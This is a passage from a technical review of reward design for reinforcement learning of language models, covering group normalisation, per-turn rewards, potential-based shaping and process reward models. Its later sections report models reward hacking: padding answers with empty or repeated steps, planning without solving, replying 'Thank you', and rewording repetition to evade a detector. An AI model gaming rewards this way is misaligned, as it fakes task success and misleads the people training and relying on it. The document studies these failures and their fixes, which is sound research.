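Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It normalises each reward within the group and only then adds them:

A_i = (R_i − mean R) / std R + w · (B_i − mean B) / std B.

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, which leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged.

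The weight w now still scales the advantages in a group where every attempt fails. The outcome term is zero there, and at w = 0.1 the four advantages are −0.11, −0.02, −0.02 and +0.16. But if every group in the batch fails, the final rescaling cancels w. The next table compares the three methods on the four-attempt example, with β or w at 0.1 and before any rescaling across the batch.

| Method | One extra search, all fail | One extra search, one success | The success itself |
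|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.92 | 0.23 | 2.31 |
| No division | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.31 |

When the outcome and the bonus are normalised separately, one search is worth w · (std R / std B) successes. In the mixed group this is 0.04, because the number of searches varies more than the outcome does. If the attempts had made 1, 1, 1 and 2 searches, it would have been 0.10. The weight sets how many standard deviations of the outcome one standard deviation of the bonus is worth, so a bonus that hardly varies gets as much influence as one that varies a lot. With w = 1, the failed attempt that made three searches in the mixed group gets an advantage of +1.03.

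The argument for GDPO is that it preserves differences in reward that GRPO loses. Suppose two attempts can each earn two rewards of 1, and the first earns neither. GRPO gives the second attempt the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both. In the tool-calling experiment, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO.

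Adjusting the weights still didn't reliably control which reward took priority. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer correctly and in under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses under either method, because the length reward was much easier to get. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised the GDPO-trained model's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

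Wang tried separate normalisation on the household agent. It prevented the collapse, but the success rate was 31.2%, well below the 49.5% reached without a bonus. Separate normalisation gives the bonus a fixed share of the update even when the bonus doesn't help the agent learn the task.

### Rewards for each turn of a search agent

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wei, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of delivering rewards: the outcome only, all rewards merged into one final score, and a separate reward for each turn. They built versions of GRPO and PPO for each.

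The GRPO experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. The search turn received a reward of 0.2 for a working tool call and 0.5 if the retrieved text contained an accepted answer. The final reward included 0.5 if the response contained an accepted answer, another 1.0 for an exact match, and up to 0.4 for correct tags.

The multi-turn version, MT-GRPO, normalises the search rewards and the final rewards separately across 21 attempts. The two turns then receive

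search turn: A_search + α · A_final

answer turn: A_final,

where α, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Multiplying all the search rewards by ten would change nothing, since normalisation removes their scale in every group. On the search turn, α alone sets the balance between search rewards and final rewards. On the answer turn, the search rewards have no weight.

When the rewards are merged, an attempt that finds the right page but gives a wrong answer in correct tags earns 1.1 in total. If most attempts in the group found nothing, that total is above average, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely along with the good search.

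The results fit this explanation. The model's searches retrieved an accepted answer about 74% of the time with merged rewards and about 79% with separate rewards. Exact matches rose much more, from 33.5% to 50.1%, so most of the improvement came from the answering turn. The model trained on the final reward alone stopped using the tool and scored zero.

MT-GRPO is hard to extend to longer tasks. Comparing second searches fairly requires several attempts from the same first search, so the number of attempts multiplies at every turn. With 21 attempts per turn, a four-turn task would require 21³ = 9,261 attempts. All attempts must also have the same number of turns. The balance between bonuses and outcome also shifts with task length. In the general formula, the first of four turns gets three bonus terms and one outcome term. At α = 0.5, the bonus terms have a combined weight of 1.75, while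 the outcome term has a weight of 0.125.

The PPO version, MT-PPO, avoids these problems. It places each turn's reward on the last token of that turn and uses the critic's estimates as the baseline. It doesn't normalise rewards within a group, so they keep the relative sizes the designer chose.

In the PPO search experiments, a larger language model scored every intermediate turn. It gave 0.1 for correct format or −0.2 for incorrect format, added 0.3 for relevant information, and subtracted 0.1 times the number of searches so far. With correct format, the first three searches earn 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if they are useful, and 0, −0.1 and −0.2 if they are not. Three useful searches therefore earn 0.3 more than one, as much as 30 points of accuracy under J′. In practice, the agent reduced its searching early in training and then held steady. Without the search penalty, its number of turns became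 erratic, and tripling the penalty lowered accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also tested PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can be impossible to undo. Solving the puzzle earned a reward of 10 and placing a box earned 1, with smaller rewards for format and a small penalty for each step that left the puzzle unsolved.

| Rewards | GRPO, one search (exact match) | PPO, seven question sets (exact match) | PPO, Sokoban (solved) |
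|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0% | 43.2% | 38.3% |
| Merged into one score | 33.5% | 42.9% | 50.8% |
| Separate for each turn | 50.1% | 44.7% | 65.6% |

The PPO gain on search questions is small, and it can't be attributed to separating the rewards alone, because the merged-reward result comes from an earlier paper whose bonuses used text matching instead of a judge. Training was steadier with separate rewards, though, and nearly 100% of responses had the correct format, up from 89.5% with the outcome reward alone.

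In principle, merging the rewards should make no difference to PPO in these search runs, which used λ = 1 and no discounting. With separate rewards, the advantage is the sum of future rewards minus the critic's prediction of that sum. With merged rewards, the total and a perfect critic's prediction would both include the bonuses already earned, which would cancel. But real critics make errors, and predicting only future rewards is probably easier than also tracking past bonuses. That may explain part of the gap on Sokoban as well.

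Wei and colleagues also split each attempt into separate training examples, one per turn. With a reward for each turn, this version scored only 29.3% on the seven question sets. It often earned high intermediate rewards but still answered wrongly, as one would expect when a search gets no credit for the final answer. Splitting must have caused part of the drop, because it also lowered the outcome-only version's score, to 33.5%.

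Crediting each turn only with its own reward worked better in *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose documents and answer questions from them. Reading turns earned an information-gain reward, which GRPO normalised separately from the score for the final answer. With the final score alone, the model reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.430, then collapsed until every attempt received the same format penalty and all the advantages were zero. With the reading rewards, F1 rose to 0.518. But each group contained only two attempts, so normalisation gave any two unequal scores the same pair of advantages, no matter how close the scores were. Exact matches fell from 24.2% to 15.0% over the second half of training, even as F1 rose.

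## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning agents collected bonuses instead of doing their tasks long before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent rode in circles around its starting point. It earned a reward during the half of each lap when it rode towards the goal and received no penalty during the rest.

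A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of added reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when later rewards count in full. In that case, a move that raises the potential earns a bonus and the reverse move costs the same amount, so a full lap earns nothing. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This holds even if the potentials are a poor guide to the task. The method is known as potential-based shaping.

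### The proof for a finite response

Take a response that starts from the prompt, s_0, and ends at the finished text, s_N, with γ = 1. The added rewards sum to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential between the endpoints appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. Now set Φ(s_N) = 0 for every finished response. The total is then −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the prompt, and

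J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s_0)].

The policy doesn't choose the prompts, so the last term is the same for every policy. J′ therefore ranks all policies exactly as J does, and the gaps between them stay the same size. A nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, as Klassen also points out.

The added rewards also cancel from any later step t onward, leaving a sum of −Φ(s_t), so the return-to-go is R − Φ(s_t). Every action available at s_t loses the same amount, so the value falls by Φ(s_t) and the advantages don't change. The potential therefore acts as a baseline in an algorithm that credits each step with its full return-to-go.

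### The potential must be zero at the end

The condition Φ(s_N) = 0 is easy to overlook, but without it the added reward can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows this using a task with two end states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has potential 0 and there is no discounting, the agent receives a total of 1,000 for reaching the first end state and 110 for reaching the second.

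Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last move to zero. That doesn't work, because the states just before the end can have the same misleading potentials. The end state must have a potential of zero, so that the last move cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated.

In the toy task, suppose the designer believes that more searching always means more progress, and sets Φ to 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches.

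| Course | Paid for searching | Taken back on answering | Average total with the end potential at zero | Average total if nothing is taken back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Search once | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Search three times | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The designer is wrong about the second and third searches, but with the end potential at zero, the added rewards sum to zero whatever the agent does, so searching once is still best. If the agent keeps the potential when it answers, searching three times earns the most total reward, and the best policy's accuracy drops from 80% to 70%.

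The potential must also be zero wherever training cuts an attempt short, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For a language model, that includes responses that hit the token limit and agents that run out of tool calls. If the toy agent could search three times, run out of calls and keep its 0.5, it would earn reward for never answering. Grześ adds that a state where one attempt is cut off can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it.

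For language models, whether a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged depends almost entirely on the end condition. The state contains all the text so far, so a model can never return to an earlier state, and every event that earned a bonus is on record. A designer can therefore define Φ(s) as the sum of the bonuses earned up to s, which makes any bonus that depends only on the text so far a difference of potentials. Even the harmful bonus of 0.10 per search has this form, with Φ equal to 0.10 times the number of searches. Writing a bonus as a difference of potentials therefore does not show that it is safe unless the last step also subtracts the accumulated total.

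### What follows for other bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward depends only on the current move and must preserve the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics and rewards, it has to take the potential-based form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the converse with these qualifications, without which it is overstated.

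Suppose two responses to the same prompt collect total bonuses of 0.3 and 0.1. If the outcome reward makes the second response the best one by 0.1, adding the bonuses puts the first ahead by 0.1. A bonus therefore leaves the best policy unchanged for every possible outcome reward only if all responses to a prompt collect the same total bonus.

A bonus of another form may be harmless on the particular task a designer has in mind. In the toy task, searching once is still best with a bonus of 0.03 per search. To show that such a bonus is safe, the designer needs to know the success rate of each course of action, which is usually unknown before training.

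Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment allows some added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged but are not potential-based. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) characterise all such rewards for a given task in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One type shifts reward between the chance results of a single action. Suppose a search tool returns its results in one of two orders, each half the time. Adding 0.1 for one order and subtracting 0.1 for the other creates noise but favours no action on average. The designer must know the odds, because if one order turns up 60% of the time, the rule adds or subtracts an average of 0.02 per search.

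### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent will find one. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on an agent's updates as using the potentials as its initial value estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. The idea still helps explain PPO. If the critic predicts zero everywhere at first, its errors on the shaped reward are the same as those of a critic that starts from Φ and trains on R alone. The potential therefore reduces what the critic has to learn if it is good and adds to it if it is bad.

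Even a perfect potential may not help if the agent's initial estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the value of each square under the best policy as its potential. Agents with initial estimates of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started from 0 learned quickly but took a long time to converge, because they could not tell an untried move from one already known to be optimal. Starting from 0.01 solved this problem.

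Potential-based shaping also can't provide a lasting incentive on a task the policy never solves. J′ differs from J by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. Where J is flat at zero, the average update from full returns is zero with or without the potential. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent trained with a potential would get a bonus for picking up the key but lose that bonus when the episode ends in failure. A critic that hasn't yet learned to expect this loss can still push the agent towards the key for a while. That may be long enough for the agent to find the door and the goal, but nothing guarantees it. The theorem also doesn't cover the policy a run has reached when it stops after a fixed number of updates.

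The cancellation also depends on how the training algorithm handles the rewards. Under standard GRPO, with the end potential at zero, the total reward for every attempt at a prompt includes the same extra term, −Φ(s_0). Subtracting the group mean removes this term, so the potential has no effect on training. The potential provides a dense signal only if the algorithm treats the steps separately, and several common ways of doing so break the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

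One is clipping, where a designer drops negative shaping rewards to avoid discouraging the model. The toy agent then keeps its 0.3 or 0.5, and the totals are again 1.1 for one search and 1.2 for three.

Normalisation can have a similar effect. If the algorithm divides search rewards by one standard deviation and final rewards by another, a gain of 0.3 and the later loss of 0.3 no longer cancel. The household agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* were trained with a bonus that was a difference of potentials, but they collapsed after the software normalised individual steps.

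The guarantee also fails if each step gets credit only for its own reward. In that case, the first step of the toy task earns an average of 0.6 for answering immediately and 0.3 for searching. The agent therefore learns to answer immediately, which is the least accurate policy, even though searching once still has the highest J′.

### Potentials that change and bonuses that fade

The original theorem assumes fixed potentials, but a designer may want to revise them as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to changing potentials in 2012. As Bahrpeyma explains, the added reward for a move between steps k and k + 1 becomes

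F_k = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s),

so the agent leaves each state with the same version of the potential with which it arrived. Suppose the toy agent earns 0.3 for its first search, and the designer then raises the potential of that state to 0.4. If the next step subtracts 0.4, the attempt has lost 0.1 for no reason. The extension also requires that each potential be known when the agent makes the move, and that the end potential stay fixed, normally at zero.

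In language-model training, the software usually scores an attempt after the model finishes it, so it can apply one version of the potential to the whole attempt, and the original theorem covers that attempt. Bahrpeyma also accepts recalculating stored experience this way, provided that both terms of every difference use the same version. The critic's target then keeps changing, which may slow learning or make it less stable, and the theory does not address that.

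Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows any bonus at first and removes it during training. In the schedule Forbes and colleagues describe, a multiplier on the bonus starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent trains on R alone, so the best policy is the same as it would be without the bonus, but the agent needs enough training time left to find it.

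With a bonus of 0.10 per search in the toy task, searching three times remains best until the multiplier on the bonus falls below one half. By then, the policy may search three times in nearly every attempt, leaving few single-search attempts to learn from. Under GRPO, normalisation also cancels the multiplier in groups where all attempts fail or all succeed, until the multiplier is practically zero.

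Other methods add the bonus, then subtract it later in the same episode. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) subtracts the accumulated bonuses at the last step, and generalized reward matching can subtract each one after a set delay. Both require that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later.

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods and PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the agent rarely earns points by chance. None of them did better than the ordinary exploration bonus, which is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Their own method did outperform the ordinary bonus. It changes the bonus only where the critics' estimates imply that the bonus would alter which action is best, so its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are. The experiment used a game-playing agent, but in a long tool-using attempt, too, a bonus for an early step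 may be taken back only hundreds of steps later.

### Claims of invariance for language models

Some recent methods use a language model to supply the potential. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a model breaks a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one between 0 and 1. The paper argues that these scores can't change the optimal policies, however wrong they are. Its proof assumes γ < 1 and an endless task, which make the last potential's contribution shrink to zero. In a finite response with γ = 1, the last potential counts in full. A numerical check on a three-state task matched the prediction, but that task has only one end state, so the scores could not favor one ending over another.

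The paper's algorithm also fails to cancel earlier bonuses when the subgoal changes. It scores the start and end of each move against the subgoal active during that move. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal with a score of 1, and the next subgoal starts at 0. The next move then subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the agent keeps a lasting bonus for completing the subgoal, even if the planner should never have proposed it. Subtracting the old score when the subgoal changes would fix this.

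*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does include the end condition. A vision-language model compares pairs of images from a robot task, and a smaller network learns a score between 0 and 1 from those preferences. The potential is 0 at every end state and 0.9 times the score everywhere else. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the robot still gains at least 0.1 on the last move after losing the potential. Because mistakes in the potential affect only the speed of learning, the method can use a small, cheap model that often labels the images wrongly.

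In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) made an earlier claim about training language models. Their reward model gives each finished response a score r_C and assigns each token an attention weight, which indicates how much the model draws on that token. The method adds w_i · r_C to token i's reward, where w_i is the token's share of the attention and the shares sum to 1. Chan and colleagues take the potential Φ to be r_C times the attention accumulated so far and conclude that the optimal policy can't change.

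At the end of the response, all the attention has accumulated and Φ equals r_C instead of 0. The potential therefore fails the end condition, and it also depends on a final score that later tokens can change. The conclusion about the optimal policy is still correct, for a simpler reason: every response earns r_C in shares and r_C again at the end. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In practice, Chan and colleagues use a weighted version,

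reward for token i = β · w_i · r_C, plus (1 − β) · r_C on the last token,

which always sums to r_C. Bahrpeyma classes this as redistribution instead of shaping, because it divides up a fixed total and adds nothing. The objective is the same for every β from 0 to 1. Chan and colleagues exclude β = 1 from their theoretical claim, but the fixed total covers that case as well.

Preserving the total reward does not guarantee correct updates. The return-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, but a token can affect them here because every earlier share depends on the final score. Suppose the last token can complete a response in two ways. One completion scores 1 and puts 10% of the attention on that token, while the other scores 0.5 and puts 60% there. At β = 1, the last token receives 0.1 in the better response and 0.3 in the worse one, so the update favours the worse response. At β = 0.5, it receives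 0.55 and 0.40, so the update favours the better one. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, and good results even at β = 1, so the distortion may be small in practice, although their theorem does not rule it out.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make a similar claim for a reward that judges the quality of reasoning. They trained a model to compare pairs of reasoning traces, all of which led to correct answers, and to prefer the better organised and more efficient trace. Its score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the thinking reward q. The full reward is

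R · (0.8 + 0.2q),

so a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. The paper states that this preserves the set of optimal policies. In the proof, the potential of an unfinished response is its thinking score if the final answer will be correct, and 0 otherwise. The differences then sum to the thinking score of the finished response.

That sum should be the same for every response to a prompt, but it varies with the quality of the reasoning. The potential at the end of a response is not zero, and the potential of an unfinished response depends on an answer that the model has not yet written. The claim is also false as worded, because two policies that always answer correctly are equally good under R, but the one with better reasoning scores higher under the new reward. Zhang and colleagues introduced the thinking reward to make that distinction.

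Multiplying by R gives a weaker guarantee. When the model only writes text and a fixed checker grades it, any correct response earns at least 0.8 and any wrong one earns 0. If the policy can choose any response to each prompt, the best policy under the new reward still answers correctly wherever a correct response exists.

Even this can fail when the agent uses tools, because they introduce chance. Suppose the toy agent's thinking reward for right answers averages 0.2 when it searches once and 0.9 when it searches three times. Multiplying accuracy by the average total reward for a right answer gives 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.672 for one search and 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686 for three, so the agent earns more by searching three times even though it is less accurate. But the best policy under this reward always keeps at least 80% of the highest achievable accuracy.

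Zhang and colleagues trained three models on science and mathematics problems, and adding the thinking reward raised average scores by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points compared with rewarding only correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the science and general reasoning average rose from 27.9% to 31.8%. These runs used GRPO, so in groups where every attempt was correct, the thinking reward alone determined the advantages. From those groups, the model learned to write reasoning that the scorer rated higher.

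## How models exploit step rewards, and methods that limit it

A process reward model can supply a bonus for every step, so a designer doesn't have to list which events to reward. But its scores are imperfect, and training reinforces whatever earns a high total reward, including steps that don't improve the answer.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early report of step rewards leaving a model worse than it was before training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its score, a number between 0 and 1. With the outcome reward alone, the model solved 30.58% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. With the step scores added, it solved 11.16% after one pass through the training data, compared with 24.90% before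 any training.

The trained model wrote long lists of empty steps. In one response, the first five steps scored 0.93 or more, but later ones consisted of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". The process reward model scored these low, at 0.12 to 0.20, but the scores were still positive, and a response can contain many steps. About 42 steps at 0.12 earn as much as a correct answer, and this response earned 146.42 in total.

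Repeated steps were also a problem. The process reward model was trained on automatic labels, which marked a step correct if a larger model continuing from it reached the right answer in at least one of eight tries. Repeating a correct step doesn't stop the larger model from reaching the right answer, so the repetition can be marked correct too.

Some obvious fixes failed. Gao and colleagues padded a sound solution with meaningless copies of a middle step or of the last sentence. With a penalty for each step, the padded versions could still earn more than the original. When the scores were divided by the number of steps, a version that repeated the last sentence enough times still scored higher. Normalising the scores only delayed the fall in accuracy, which was 29.66% after two passes through the data and 12.36% after five.

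### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step reward. Write p_k for the score of step k in a solution with K steps. The first method, Clip, subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive:

r_k = min(p_k − η, 0).

With a Clip threshold of 0.8, for example, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing, and an empty step that scores 0.13 loses 0.67. An extra step can therefore never raise the total. Clip still changes the objective, because it turns the bonus into a penalty for steps that score below the threshold. A model can reduce this penalty by making fewer mistakes or by writing fewer steps.

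The second method, Delta, pays the difference between a step's score and the next one:

- r_k = p_k − p_{k+1} for every step before the last two
- r_{K−1} = p_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- r_K = 0 for the last step, which has the outcome reward to guide it

The sign is opposite to that of a progress reward, which is positive when the score rises. The table gives accuracy on MATH, both when the model always picks the most probable token and when it samples from its own probabilities.

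| Rewards used in training | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome and raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both methods prevented the collapse, but the step scores then improved accuracy little beyond the outcome reward alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the combined method on six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH, accuracy with sampled answers rose for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When the most probable token was always chosen instead, accuracy rose for five models and fell for one, by less than a point in each case.

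### What Delta optimises

Delta's rewards telescope:

(p_1 − p_2) + (p_2 − p_3) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1} = p_1.

If the step scores have weight α, the total reward for a response is R + αp_1, where p_1 is the score of the first step. Empty steps later in the response add nothing to this total. In theory, the objective therefore differs from E[R] only by αE[p_1].

PPO, however, credits each step with its return-to-go. For every step k except the last, Delta's rewards from that step onward sum to p_k, the step's own score. As Gao and colleagues derive, the update therefore multiplies ∇ log π for that step by R + αp_k.

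This update does not follow the gradient of the summed return. When the model writes its second step, p_1 is already fixed and acts as a baseline, so the gradient of E[R + αp_1] needs only R as that step's multiplier. Delta adds αp_2, which depends on the step being credited, so its contribution does not average to zero.

Suppose two solutions share a first step that scores 0.9 and a third step that gives the answer. The second step scores 0.4 in the first solution and 0.8 in the second. With α = 1, the step rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0 in the first solution and 0.1, 0.8 and 0 in the second. Both sets add up to 0.9, but the update credits the second step with 0.4 in the first solution and 0.8 in the second, on top of R.

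The mismatch arises because a step can affect earlier rewards, which the return-to-go leaves out, as with Chan and colleagues' attention shares. Under Delta, the reward for step 1 contains −p_2. The update for step 2 includes the +p_2 in that step's reward but omits the −p_2 that would cancel it. If the software instead gave the reward p_1 − p_2 after the second step, the return-to-go from that step would be R + αp_1 regardless of what the step was. The later scores would then act only as a baseline, as a potential does.

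Delta gives a dense signal because its update departs from the summed return. At each point, the update favours the step with the highest immediate score and ignores how that step affects later scores. In general, no single objective has this update as its gradient, because early steps determine which later situations arise but get no credit for the scores there. The signal may still be useful if the scores are good, but the telescoping sum doesn't show that it is safe.

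A small incentive to pad remains. The last step receives credit R, and every other step receives R + αp_k. When the model is ready to answer, an empty step that scores 0.13 therefore gets slightly more credit than the answer would, provided the answer still follows. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because clipped scores are never positive. This might be why the combination did best on the most-probable-token measure, but the gap is less than a point.

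### Scoring a response by its worst step

Process reward models work better for choosing among finished responses than for reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that these models often beat outcome-level scorers at choosing responses, but that outcome rewards can beat them in reinforcement learning. When choosing, engineers commonly judge a response by its lowest step score. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies this practice to training by using the lowest step score as GRPO's reward for the whole response.

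Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum step score to assign credit to individual steps. They argue that adding up scores is the main cause of reward hacking, even when wrong steps score below zero. In their example, a nine-step response from training, the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The table leaves out the baseline, and its last column applies their formula at the setting they used in training.

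| Step | Score | Credit if scores are summed | Credit based on the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
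| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Planning steps are easier to get right than solving steps, so a model rewarded with summed step scores can get a higher reward by stopping before it solves anything. Here, the three planning steps alone would score 2.71, while the full response scores 2.54. Step 4 scored 0.90 but gets negative credit because of the mistakes after it. One model trained this way answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps about which identities to use and never calculated the result.

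The method, called PURE, replaces each score r_i with

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T).

The fraction is a softmax weight, which is larger for lower scores. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the worst step. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets zero. The return-to-go then equals the lowest score at every step up to and including the worst one, and zero afterwards. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1. In a shorter test, average accuracy was 45.6% at that setting and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.

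Scoring a response by its minimum step reward removes the incentive to add easy steps, but this objective also differs from E[R]. The score depends only on the least convincing step, whether or not the answer is right. A correct solution with one clumsy step can rank below an unfinished solution with no clumsy steps, or below a polite sentence that contains no mathematics.

The softmax weights also cause a timing problem like Delta's, since the reward for an early step depends on later scores. For example, when T is near zero and the first of two steps scores 0.3, a second step that scores 0.5 leaves the minimum at 0.3 and gets no credit. A second step that scores 0.2 lowers the minimum but gets a credit of 0.2, because it is now the worst step. The update therefore favours the weaker step. When the worst score is negative, the update goes in the right direction, because a new worst step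 gets negative credit. The flaw matters mainly in responses where the process reward model detects no mistake.

Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on five mathematics benchmarks. In the mixed version, every problem had step scores, but only 800 of about 8,000 also had a reference answer and therefore an outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome only | Step scores only | Step scores, with outcomes on 10% |
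|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

On one benchmark, runs with step scores reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the updates that runs with the outcome reward needed. Runs that summed the step scores collapsed at update 25, whether or not they also used outcome rewards, and their average accuracy fell to around 30% by update 80.

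The table makes step scores alone look better than they were, because it reports each model's best checkpoint. Every run that used only step scores eventually collapsed, in one case at update 270, when the step reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers dropped. The mixed version stayed stable. Its five-point lead over the outcome reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%. The evidence that a few reference answers keep training stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they greatly improve accuracy.

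Besides planning without solving, Cheng and colleagues found two other kinds of reward hacking, and in both the model wrote very few steps. In one, it put its whole solution into a single step by leaving out the blank lines that the software used to separate steps. The cause was the way the software tried to apply a baseline. It subtracted the average step reward b of the other responses from each step's reward, which lowers the return-to-go by nb when n steps remain. This isn't a true baseline, because n depends on what the model does next. When b is positive, the subtraction penalizes every extra step. Cheng and colleagues solved this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

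In the other kind, the model did no mathematics and replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The runs trained on step scores alone ended this way. A process reward model of this type scores a step using only the question and the text so far, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows a harmless opening. Minimum scoring strengthens the incentive, because a response with one harmless step has no weaker step to lower its score. An outcome reward catches these replies because they contain no correct answer.

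However, the outcome reward did not prevent every collapse. In a mixed run with doubled step rewards, some responses reached the right answer but repeated themselves at great length. The checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates of their first appearance. Cheng and colleagues then gave no reward to correct responses in which a program detected heavy repetition. This hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

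### Averages and step counts

An average is another way to stop the total from growing with length. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried one with a process reward model that writes out its judgements. It marks each step as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict y on the whole response, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The training had no reference answers, so this verdict took the place of R. One version of the reward was

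0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · y.

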